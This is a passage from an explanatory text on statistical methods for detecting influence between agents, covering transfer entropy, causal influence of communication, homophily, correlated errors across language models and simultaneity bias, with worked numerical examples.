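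Transfer entropy gives the right direction of influence in a simple case. Suppose A repeats its last action with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches, and B always copies A's previous action. B's action agrees with A's next action 82% of the time, so the time-delayed mutual information from B to A is 0.32 bits, even though B has no effect on A. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero, because B's action doesn't improve the prediction of A's next action once A's past is known. The transfer entropy from A to B is 0.47 bits.

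The size of the transfer entropy is less reliable. B copies whatever A does, so an experimenter who controlled A would control B completely, and the information flow from A to B is 1 bit. The transfer entropy is lower because A seldom switches, which makes B fairly predictable from its own past. Like counterfactual influence, it shrinks as A becomes more predictable. It falls to 0.08 bits if A repeats itself with probability 0.99, and to zero if A never switches. In the example with the weekly posts, the transfer entropy would also be zero, even if B sold only because A had posted.

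Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive the size of this shortfall for linear systems. Their measure of causal response is how strongly a typical fluctuation in A moves B at the next step, compared with the noise in B. They measure Granger causality as the proportional increase in prediction error when A is left out. If A affects B but B doesn't affect A, then

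Granger measure = causal response × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between A's and B's current states. The regression without A can use B's state as a partial substitute for A's, so it credits B's past with some of what A did. A correlation of 0.5 hides a quarter of the response, and a correlation of 0.9 hides 81%. A follower tends to resemble its leader, so some of the shortfall can come from the influence itself.

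Cattafesta and colleagues also prove that in these systems, conditioning on more variables can only widen the gap. In brain scans of 10 people, covering 80 regions, the Granger measure was 39.4% below the causal response when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% below when they included all the other regions too. They calculated the causal response from a linear model fitted to the same scans, without stimulating anyone's brain. The comparison shows how much the two calculations differ, but both could be wrong about the brain if the model left out a common cause.

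An analyst of recorded behaviour who conditions on only a few agents therefore risks attributing to A an effect that came from elsewhere, while one who conditions on many can miss most of an effect that A had.

### Messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed experimentally that messages can be informative without influencing anyone. It distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where a message changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. Most measures in use at the time captured only positive signalling.

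The experiment used *matrix games*, in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives each agent's reward for every combination. Before acting, the agents took turns sending each other one symbol, without a penalty. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 actions and 4, 6 or 10 symbols to choose from. Both agents could see both reward tables, and their interests overlapped only partly. The agents learned by reinforcement over 250,000 rounds.

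When the rewards stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random rewards for each round, which made the other agent's choice harder to predict, and the messages seemed to carry meaning. In games with two actions, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, known as *speaker consistency*, was about 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random messages. A chart of one pair's behaviour showed an agent clearly signalling what it was about to do.

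To test whether the messages mattered, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents and replaced each symbol an agent sent with a random one before the other agent received it. No message could help either agent, so speaker consistency should have disappeared if agents had learned to signal because it was useful. The table shows the results of this and two other variations.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
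|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference. The agents' rewards were also about the same. In games with two actions, they were 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 without.

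The correlation arose because each agent's neural network produced both its action and its message from the same internal layers. To choose good actions, the network had to learn clearly different representations for games that called for different actions. The message output used the same representations, so it tended to produce different symbols for different actions even if its own weights were random. The internal representation was therefore a common cause of the message and the action. Most of the correlation disappeared when actions and messages came from separate networks.

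The messages were also of little use to a listener. When Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, leaving out the agent's message barely reduced accuracy. The reward tables, which both agents could see, already contained the same information. Results were similar for agents that remembered the previous five rounds. Their speaker consistency persisted when messages were scrambled, but not when separate networks were used.

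Lowe and colleagues expect that this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, though they do not claim that it is common. Language models also produce messages and decisions with the same network. If a model announces a plan and then carries it out, the match shows that the announcement was informative, but not that any other agent acted on it.

### The causal influence of communication

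To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*, or CIC. It applies to messages the counterfactual influence that Jaques and colleagues developed at about the same time. Lowe and colleagues change only the message, calculate the mutual information between message and action within each game, and average over many games:

CIC = average over games of Σ P(m) P(b | m) ln [ P(b | m) / Σ P(m′) P(b | m′) ]

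The outer sum runs over messages m and the listener's actions b, and P(m) is the probability that the speaker sends m in that game.

This formula gives zero if changing the message makes no difference. In the published results, however, the minimum is 1.386 for games with two actions, 1.792 for four and 2.303 for eight. These are the natural logarithms of the numbers of available symbols (4, 6 and 10), which equal the entropy, in nats, of a symbol chosen uniformly at random. The reported figures therefore seem to include the uncertainty of the message itself. Lowe and colleagues do not explain this, and their algorithm as printed would give a minimum of zero. But they describe the minimum as the value when changing the message has no effect, so the useful figure is how far a result lies above it.

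By that standard, the listeners hardly responded. With two actions, the average was 0.022 nats above the minimum, while a fully responsive listener could reach 0.69. With four and eight actions, the averages were 0.005 and 0.000 nats above the minimum. The share of games within 2% of the minimum was 89.3% with two actions, 97.9% with four and 99.9% with eight.

Lowe and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a listener responds to every message but the usual statistic, *instantaneous coordination*, is zero. This statistic is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, pooled over all games. Suppose a speaker always truthfully announces "left" or "right". In half the games the listener does best by matching the speaker, and in the other half by doing the opposite. A listener that always gives the best reply will go left half the time after either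 message, so the pooled mutual information is zero. Within each game the message completely determines the reply, and CIC detects this because it compares messages in the same game.

Removing the messages and checking whether performance falls is not a safe substitute. Neural networks can fail when their inputs differ from those they trained on, so blanking out messages may lower performance even if the messages were useless. To measure how much communication helps, Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel.

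This form of CIC measures only the effect on the listener's next action. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends it to the effect of all the speaker's earlier messages on one action, by comparing the listener's policy with a second network that predicts the listener's actions without access to the messages. The paper uses this score in training to encourage listeners to attend to messages, so that speakers have a reason to send useful ones.

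The same distinctions apply to language models. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that agents' actions in several games shared information with the numerical messages they had received. The test compared the real data with versions in which whole streams of messages had been swapped between runs. This rules out chance but not a shared cause, because when agents play repeatedly, earlier moves can affect both what one agent sends and what the other does. Random numbers presented in the same way had no effect on decisions. That could mean that the agents respond only to meaningful messages, or that the association came from something other than the messages. Swapping one real message for another while keeping the history fixed would distinguish these explanations.

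*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* makes this kind of swap with models that exchange internal activations, replacing the sender's message about the current problem with one it produced for a different problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, messages lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by only 1 percentage point overall. But a message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. Because these two effects nearly cancel, the messages seem hardly to matter if one looks only at the overall score.

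### The dispute over transfer entropy

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue that transfer entropy can overestimate the flow of information and underestimate influence. Both of their examples use the xor rule introduced earlier.

In their example of overestimation, A tosses a fair coin at every step, and B's next action is the xor of A's and B's last actions. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, yet neither A's past nor B's past alone helps predict B's next action. An analyst who started with A's past and then added B's would credit the whole bit to B. James and colleagues conclude that the information comes from both pasts together, so it is wrong to describe it as flowing from A.

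This is an objection to how people interpret the number, not a case of false influence. Changing A's action would reverse B's next action every time, so A has a large influence on B by the interventional definition, and the transfer entropy correctly detects this influence.

The example of underestimation is more serious for anyone looking for influence. A and B both toss coins, and a third agent, C, acts on the xor of their last tosses. The transfer entropy to C is zero from either A or B alone, even though changing either toss would reverse C's action. A network drawn from these scores would show three unconnected agents. Conditional transfer entropy detects the influence, giving 1 bit from A given B and 1 bit from B given A. But C's action contains only 1 bit in total, so these figures can't be separate contributions.

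People often assume that conditioning on B subtracts B's contribution and leaves A's. James and colleagues explain why it doesn't, using *partial information decomposition*, which divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

I(A, B; C) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information about a target C is available from either source, A or B, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. The mutual information between A and C is the redundant part plus A's unique part. Conditioning on B removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic part. Transfer entropy conditions on the target's past, so it combines the information available only from the source's past with the information available only from the two pasts together.

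James and colleagues suggest that unique information alone might be a good measure of flow, but note that no way of calculating it is broadly accepted. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the proposed measures. Even with an agreed definition, decomposition would not be a test of influence, because the result depends only on the joint distribution. In the example of the two advisers who repeat the same coin toss, all the information they provide about B's action is redundant, whichever adviser B follows.

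James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's information flow has the same flaw, although it relies on interventions. In the earlier xor case, it gives a full bit to each of A and B when someone imposes the other's action, so it doesn't divide the credit between them either. But we don't need to divide the credit to find out whether changing A would change C.

Lizier and Prokopenko had offered a way to settle much of this dispute eight years earlier. They argue that information transfer and causal effect are different quantities, and recommend transfer entropy for measuring how much the source helps to predict the target, and information flow for measuring causal effect.

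They compared transfer entropy and information flow in a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update together by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and moving patterns called *gliders* travel across it. In the background, transfer entropy was close to zero because each cell's past was enough to predict its next state. Information flow was high there because changing a neighbour's state would have changed the cell's next state. Along the gliders, transfer entropy was high in the direction of travel, while information flow was about the same as in the background.

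The background persists only because the cells keep affecting one another, so someone planning to interfere with it needs to measure information flow. Finding where new information is travelling requires transfer entropy, because a glider brings a cell something that the cell's past did not predict. Like the background cells, two colleagues who exchange the same routine messages every day may depend heavily on each other, even though neither tells the other anything new.

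How closely transfer entropy matches information flow depends on how much of the target's past the calculation includes. Averaged over the automaton, the information flow from each cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour was 0.193 bits with 16 steps of the target's past, but 0.521 bits with only one step. Including a long history removes everything the target's past could predict, even effects that neighbours really had. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore suggest that when nobody can intervene, conditional transfer entropy can approximate causal effect if it includes exactly the past states that directly affect the target.

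This requires knowing which agents and past states those are, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out. Lizier and Prokopenko also found positive transfer entropy between cells two places apart over a single step, although the rule makes such an influence impossible. The distant cell was correlated with a closer one that had an effect. The data must also include the right combinations of events. If a short circuit starts a fire only near flammable material, and the data include no short circuit there without another trigger, transfer entropy will miss the link. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, derive both quantities from synergy and redundancy, but stress that they are related but not equivalent.

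### Flocks and groups of language models

Researchers often use transfer entropy to identify leaders in groups of animals or cells. *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on simulated flocks in which the leaders were known. Each particle moves at constant speed and steers towards a weighted average of nearby particles' headings, with random noise. The simplest simulations had one leader and one follower, and the follower had no effect on the leader.

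Transfer entropy from the follower to the leader was nevertheless positive whenever the leader's heading depended on its own previous heading, as it normally would for a real animal. In one version, the leader kept its heading on every second step and chose a new one at random on the others. A simplified version with coins shows why the transfer entropy was positive. Suppose A tosses a new coin on every second step and repeats the result on the step in between, while B copies A's previous action. An analyst knows both agents' current actions but not which kind of step comes next. If the actions differ, A must have just tossed its coin, so it will repeat itself next. B's action therefore helps to predict A's next action, and the transfer entropy from B to A is 0.12 bits, although B has no influence on A. Including one more step of A's past would reduce it to zero.

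Sattari and colleagues divide transfer entropy into an *intrinsic* part, meant to come from the source alone, and a synergistic part. In the version with alternating steps, all of the false influence was synergistic, so the intrinsic part was correctly zero. But when the leader's heading always depended on its previous one, even the intrinsic part was positive from follower to leader. They attribute this to the leader's earlier history, which affected both particles. They also say that such measures are not enough on their own to identify causes.

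Decomposing the data on a single pair could give a clue about interactions in the rest of the group, at least when the model of the flock is right. Sattari and colleagues simulated larger groups in which leaders and followers affected each other, and increased the number of followers from 1 to 15. The synergistic part from the leader to a given follower shrank if the followers also affected one another, but stayed about the same if they didn't.

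Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied information decomposition to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl randomly assigned 200 groups to each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, and instructions with personas that also told agents to think about what the others might do.

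Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, meaning that agents' guesses predicted the group's future better jointly than separately. In one test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence depends on pooling the groups. Another measure, how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, was about zero with plain instructions or personas alone, but clearly positive when agents were told to think about the others. The overall success rate did not differ significantly between conditions.

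Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment supports the causal claim that asking agents to think about others changed how the group's behaviour fitted together. It doesn't measure how much one agent influenced another, and Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. One agent's guess can affect the others only by changing whether the total is too high or too low. But all ten agents respond to the same feedback, so their guesses can be related even in rounds where no single agent could have changed the feedback by guessing differently. To measure one agent's influence, an experimenter could alter its guess, recalculate the feedback and see what the others do next.

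*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's work to argue for this kind of analysis when people claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts. This use is reasonable because such a claim concerns the structure of the group's behaviour rather than one member's effect on another. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting attacks that spread between language-model agents, makes a stronger-sounding claim by calling conditional transfer entropy "causal influence", but it uses the term in an explicitly operational sense. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate an agent, but it does not show that muting the agent would stop the attack.

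## Common causes: shared surroundings, similar agents and shared models

Two agents that never interact can behave alike because something else affects both, as in the system where A and B copy the same signal. In real data, the common cause is seldom labeled. The agents may share an environment, or they may have become linked because they were already similar. AI agents may also run on the same model, or on models with similar training.

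### Shared surroundings

Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students who move to the same neighbourhood. During the year, fast-food restaurants replace its grocery shop and gym. One student starts eating there immediately and gains weight. The other resists until winter and exams arrive, then gains weight too. A researcher who knew only about their friendship and their weights might conclude that the first student influenced the second.

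Something similar may happen among AI agents on Moltbook. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's later posts moved closer in meaning to a post it had commented on. The later posts were as likely to move away from that post as towards it, and the results were almost the same as for a random baseline. Li and colleagues suggest that any slight remaining similarity came from timing, such as two agents writing about the same breaking news.

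If the analyst knows which agents share an environment, the simplest fix is to add a term for each environment to the regression. Ogburn thinks this may work well when communities are clearly defined, but often nobody knows which communities matter or who belongs to them. A term that stays fixed over time also removes only lasting differences between environments, so accounting for a gym that closes halfway through the year would require a term that changes over time.

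### Why linked agents resemble each other

Another pair of Ogburn's students, Pat and Lee, become friends because recent injuries forced both to give up running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee follows a few months later. The injuries caused both the friendship and the weight gain. This is homophily, which is harder to correct for than a shared neighbourhood because the relevant trait could be almost anything.

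Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that observational data cannot separate influence from homophily on a hidden trait without further assumptions. Their argument has five steps:

1. Each agent has a hidden trait that affects its behaviour.
2. The trait also affects who links to whom, for example because similar agents link more often.
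3. A link between A and B is therefore a common effect of A's trait and B's trait, which makes it a collider.
4. A study of linked pairs selects on this collider, so within the study A's trait carries information about B's, even if the two are unrelated in the whole population.
5. A's past behaviour is evidence about A's trait, which is evidence about B's trait, which helps to predict what B does next. A's past therefore predicts B's future even if A has no influence on B.

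Linked agents' actions can be strongly correlated just because similar agents link to each other. Suppose each agent has a hidden trait, 0 or 1, set by its own fair coin flip. Two agents link only if their traits match, and each agent's action matches its own trait with probability 0.9. The correlation between actions is zero across all pairs of agents but 0.64 among linked pairs, the same as in the three systems with the same data. Yet forcing one agent in a linked pair to act differently would never change what the other does.

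Controlling for B's past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because past behaviour only partly reveals the trait. Suppose linked agents A and B share a trait and each act twice, with independent errors, and B chose 1 the first time. If A also chose 1, both agents probably have trait 1, and B chooses 1 again with probability 0.89. If A chose 0, the evidence about their trait is evenly balanced, and the probability is 0.5. A's first action therefore seems to change the probability that B chooses 1 again by 0.39, even though B's first action is the same in both cases.

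Ogburn describes a common refinement: controlling for both agents' earlier behaviour, which is meant to capture how similar they already were. In the example, if both agents chose 1 at the start, B's chance of choosing 1 two steps later is 0.90 if A chose 1 in between and 0.82 if A chose 0, so the false effect is smaller but still present. A longer record would shrink it further, because the trait in this example never changes and affects every action. But Pat and Lee's injuries had not yet affected their weight when they met, so no record of earlier weights would have revealed them. Similarity can also affect how strong a friendship is and how long it lasts, which past weights don't capture either.

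According to Shalizi and Thomas, the analyst can close the false path by observing either every part of the trait that affects behaviour or every part that affects links. Assuming all the relationships are linear does not close it, and neither does adding a third person to the analysis.

### Comparing the two directions of a link

In a study of obesity, Christakis and Fowler (2007) tried to get around this problem using one-way friendships, in which one person names another as a friend but is not named back. Similarity is symmetric, so one might expect homophily to produce equal associations in both directions. If the named friend's weight predicts the namer's better than the namer's predicts the friend's, that would suggest influence.

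Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who did not influence each other. Each had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and people with similar traits were more likely to be acquainted. Each person named one acquaintance as a friend, and was more likely to choose someone near the middle of the range. Behaviour started as a curved function of the trait and then grew faster for people with higher trait values. In 5,000 simulations, the average regression coefficient was 0.026 from the named friend to the namer and 0.002 in the other direction. The first coefficient was larger, which would suggest influence, in about 77% of simulations. The test is based on the assumption that this would happen only half the time without influence.

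The test fails because the people named by others differ systematically from those who name them. In this simulation, the people named are closer to the middle of the trait's range, where behaviour relates differently to the trait. Ogburn gives a simpler reason why similarity can be lopsided. Lee may be the person most like Pat, while the person most like Lee is someone else who has exactly the same injury as Lee.

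Shalizi and Thomas did not choose their settings to maximise the asymmetry, and it shrank when they controlled for more past behaviour. They also don't show that homophily explains the obesity findings. But an analyst who finds an asymmetry still has to argue that homophily could not have produced one that large.

### How large the error can be

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) estimated the size of the error for Yahoo! Go, a mobile service. They had records of 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger, including who messaged whom and who adopted the service on each day of its first five months. Adoption looked contagious, because friends were between two and six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been with adoption dates shuffled at random.

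To allow for homophily, Aral and colleagues used 46 characteristics, such as age, location and the kinds of page a user viewed, to calculate each user's *propensity score*, here the probability of having a friend who had adopted. They then matched users who had an adopter friend with users who had the same score but no adopter friend. In the first two weeks, users with at least one adopter friend were about 9 times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about 3 times as likely as matched users. For users with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate 7 times as large as the matched one. The random comparison's error was greatest among early adopters, who were unusually similar to their adopter friends.

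Aral and colleagues attribute at most 49.8% of adoptions by people with adopter friends to influence. They call this an upper bound because friends may share tastes that the data don't capture, or may have seen the same advertisements. The overestimate of influence could therefore be even larger. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) used a machine-learning algorithm to infer users' preferences from their earlier adoptions, then matched users on those preferences. This reduced the estimated influence more than matching on the earlier adoptions did. But a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate, and neither study's central comparison included an experiment that could determine whether its estimates were accurate.

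Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, had such an experiment. Facebook had randomly hidden some stories about friends' shared links from users who would otherwise have seen them. Users shared the same link 0.130% of the time when they saw the friend's story and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, so seeing the story made them 6.8 times as likely to share. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend share the link, as an observational study would have to.

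| Information used for adjustment | Estimated effect (times as likely to share) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| The same, plus past sharing from the link's own website instead | 8.8 | 29% |
| All of the above | 7.4 | 10% |

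Adjusting for a single well-chosen record of past behaviour helped more than adjusting for thousands of less relevant ones, and the full adjustment gave an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. However, this depended on users having a history with the website. For the fifth of websites that had been least popular beforehand, all the observational estimates remained about equally biased. New behaviours are therefore the hardest to study this way, although they are often the ones where people most want to know about influence.

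The size of the error also depends on the measure. The average causal effect, which is a difference in probabilities, was 0.111 percentage points in the experimental estimate and 0.126 in the unadjusted one, an overestimate of only 13%. People rarely shared a link they had not seen a friend share, so even attributing all sharing to influence would have given only 0.130. The same kind of confounding could distort the difference far more where agents often take an action without being influenced, as when several language models answer the same question.

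### Agents that share a model

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models give the same wrong answer, using 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

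Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared each pair of models with what one would expect from their error rates and from how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. Their score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

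so zero means no more agreement than expected. For 38 models on ten sets of questions, the average score ranged from about 0.17 for pairs with the most similar patterns in their text to 0.09 for the least similar. It hardly changed with how similar the models' open-ended answers were in meaning, so choosing models that seem to say different things may not make their errors more independent. This correction could also remove too much. If an option tempts every model because they all learned from the same web pages, the baseline counts the effect of shared training as ordinary temptation.

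Recent models also tend to make the same errors when judging other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as different Gemini models did. Adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each item made almost no difference. The study did not identify the cause of the shared errors.

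Some of the correlation between models' errors may come from faults in the answer key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which a whole panel of models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. In two of them, the models were right and the grading was wrong. In the other four, the models shared a convention or a rule of thumb. In one of these, all four models gave an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram. Faulty labels matter most for accurate judges. If 3% of the labels were wrong and three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% otherwise erred independently, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.3.

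Other shared features of the set-up can produce joint errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces much of the pattern in its data to models' preference for certain answer letters, and some to shared prompts and random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices. Rotating the answer options left little of the pattern. The paper therefore warns against treating joint errors as proof that models lack the same knowledge.

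Agreement among models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, whatever causes the agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven medical AI systems on real patient cases, pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. Checking whether a model repeats its answer doesn't reliably expose a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some wrong answers that each gave repeatedly, though the sample was only 46 questions.

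Two agents that give the same wrong answer in a transcript might each have reached it alone. Training fixes how each model tends to respond, so the shared cause is usually the question itself, and some questions mislead both agents. With software agents, unlike people, an engineer can check for this by repeating a single question many times with the same inputs and separate random seeds. Across these repeats, one agent's errors are unrelated to the other's unless the agents communicate. If both agents give the same answer every time, repeats can't show whether one influences the other, and someone has to change what one of them says.

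Influence between agents can also look like a difference between models. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 100 people in two groups, with most links inside a group. Each person chose one of two options at random, then repeatedly copied a random neighbour. Group membership soon predicted people's choices, although it had no direct effect on them, and in one run the direction of the association reversed over time. If agents built on one model mostly read each other's messages, they could develop shared habits in the same way, and an analyst might wrongly attribute those habits to the model.

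### Remedies and their assumptions

Adjusting for recorded characteristics works if, among agents with the same characteristics, exposure to the source is as good as random and some agents were exposed while others were not. The Facebook results suggest that the most useful characteristic to adjust for is the target's history of the behaviour being studied. For language-model agents, the equivalent would be the full prompt, the model version and everything the agent had read, much of which an engineer can log.

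When the relevant trait is hidden, the network may contain clues to it. Homophily tends to produce clusters of similar agents, so an analyst could find the clusters and compare agents within them. Shalizi and Thomas warn that this generally leaves some confounding. The method removes all the confounding only if the pattern of links reveals each agent's cluster so completely that behaviour adds no information about it, and assuming the wrong kind of cluster could make the problem worse.

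They also suggest ignoring the links, which avoids selecting on the collider. The analyst splits the agents into two random halves, tests whether one half's past behaviour improves predictions of the other half's, and averages the results over many splits. This test could show that influence exists somewhere in the network, but not who influences whom. It has little statistical power, and it fails if one agent's hidden trait affects another agent by some route other than observed behaviour. A news event that reached both halves could also produce a false sign of influence.

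A *negative control* is a comparison in which influence is impossible or very unlikely, so any apparent effect must be an error. Shalizi and Thomas describe a design by Elwert and Christakis, who used ex-wives as a comparison when studying how a wife's death affects her husband's health. The design adds a third person who is as similar to the target as the source is, but who has no influence on the target. This person's apparent effect estimates the bias. Among software agents, the control could be an agent C that runs the same model and reads the same news as A, but whose messages never reach B. If A's past behaviour seems to raise B's chance of selling by 0.39 and C's seems to raise it by 0.30, A's estimated influence is the difference, 0.09. This assumes that the common causes connect B to A and to C equally strongly, and that C doesn't reach B through another agent.

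If no suitable control exists, an analyst can use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. In the example where only agents with matching traits link, suppose each agent's action matches its trait with probability q. The correlation between linked agents is then (2q − 1)², so a correlation of 0.64 requires q = 0.9. If the analyst had good reason to believe that no hidden trait predicts behaviour with more than 80% accuracy, homophily could account for a correlation of at most 0.36, and the rest would need another explanation. This limit is only as reliable as that belief and the assumed form of the hidden cause. Shalizi and Thomas propose a similar limit for the test that compares two directions, but they do not calculate one.

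### Fewer independent observations than agents

Even an analyst who removed all the confounding could still be far too confident in the result. Standard errors usually assume that observations are independent, but linked agents tend to resemble each other, whether because of influence, homophily or shared surroundings. Each additional agent therefore provides partly redundant information. Ogburn expresses this as an *effective sample size*, which for an average over n agents is

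effective sample size = n / (1 + c)

where c is the sum of one agent's correlations with all the others, averaged over agents.

Suppose 1,000 agents form groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two members of a group and none between groups. Then c is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the 1,000 agents provide as much information as 357 independent ones. The true standard error is 1.67 times the usual one, so a 95% confidence interval computed from the usual one would contain the true value only about 76% of the time. Ogburn adds that if dependence is strong and widespread enough, the average may not approach the normal distribution these intervals rely on.

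Hossain and colleagues show how this can change a conclusion. Their main panel had ten judges, five smaller models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so by the same formula the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. They then tested, on samples of 100 response pairs, whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses to another. For one category of questions, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation. In other categories, such as mathematics, the counting method made almost no difference.

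If 50 agents exchange 10,000 messages in a single run, the messages are not 10,000 independent tests of whether agent A influences agent B. Separate runs are much closer to independent observations when the agents start each run with fresh memories and receive independently chosen tasks.

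## Mutual influence and delayed effects

Two agents, A and B, may behave alike because each responds to the other. A's messages shape B's answers, and B's answers shape A's next messages, so a record of their behaviour mixes two influences. Even without a common cause, an analyst can mistake B's effect on A for A's effect on B.

### Agents that respond to each other

Suppose two traders each decide how much to buy, and each takes account of the other's decision:

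a = βb + u

b = γa + v

Here a and b are the amounts A and B buy, and u and v are independent noise with equal variance. The influence of A on B is γ, because setting a from outside changes b by γ for each unit. But an analyst who regresses b on a gets a slope of

(γ + β) / (1 + β²)

This follows from solving the two equations, which gives a proportional to u + βv and b proportional to γu + v. Their covariance is therefore proportional to γ + β, and the variance of a to 1 + β².

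If γ = 0 and β = 0.5, the slope is 0.4, although A has no influence on B. If γ = −0.5 and β = 0.5, the slope is zero even though A does influence B. This error is called *simultaneity bias*, and more data doesn't reduce it.

A random outside change to one agent can separate the two influences. Suppose β = γ = 0.5, so the regression slope is 0.8, and someone gives A a random bonus that directly raises its purchases by 1. Because A and B influence each other, A's purchases end up 1.33 higher and B's 0.67 higher. Dividing B's increase by A's gives 0.5, the correct value of γ, A's influence on B. The bonus is an *instrumental variable*, and the method works only if the bonus affects B solely through A.

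### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in 1993. Members of a group often behave alike, perhaps because each responds to how the others behave. But they may instead respond to what the others are like, such as how well informed they are. Suppose an agent's trading depends on its own information in one of two ways:

- In system 1, trading = own information + 0.5 × the group's average trading.
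- In system 2, trading = own information + the group's average information.

Averaging the first equation over a large group shows that average information is half of average trading, so the two systems predict the same trading by every agent. Manski named this the *reflection problem* because the group's average behaviour merely reflects its members' characteristics, much as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it.

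The systems still respond differently to an intervention. If someone paid every agent to trade one more unit, average trading would rise by 2 units in system 1, where agents react to each other's trading, and by 1 unit in system 2.

A reliable map of who observes whom can help separate B's influence on A from A's influence on B. If C affects B and B affects A, but A never observes C, then C's information can serve as an outside source of variation in B's behavior for measuring B's effect on A. This fails if the map misses a link from C to A, or if the agents formed their links because they were already similar.

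### Loops and the speed of measurement

Drawing the system unrolled over time removes the loop created by mutual influence, but the analyst can use the drawing with real data only by measuring faster than the agents react.

Suppose B acts at random every second and ignores A, while A's action is half of B's previous action plus noise with the same variance as B's actions. In a second-by-second log, A's past is unrelated to B's next action, correctly showing no influence of A on B. If the log keeps only each agent's total for each minute, regressing B's total on A's total for the same minute gives a slope of 0.39, almost the same error as before. Time order no longer helps much either. Regressing A's total on B's total for the previous minute gives a slope of only 0.008, because only one of A's 60 responses to a minute of B's actions falls in the next minute.

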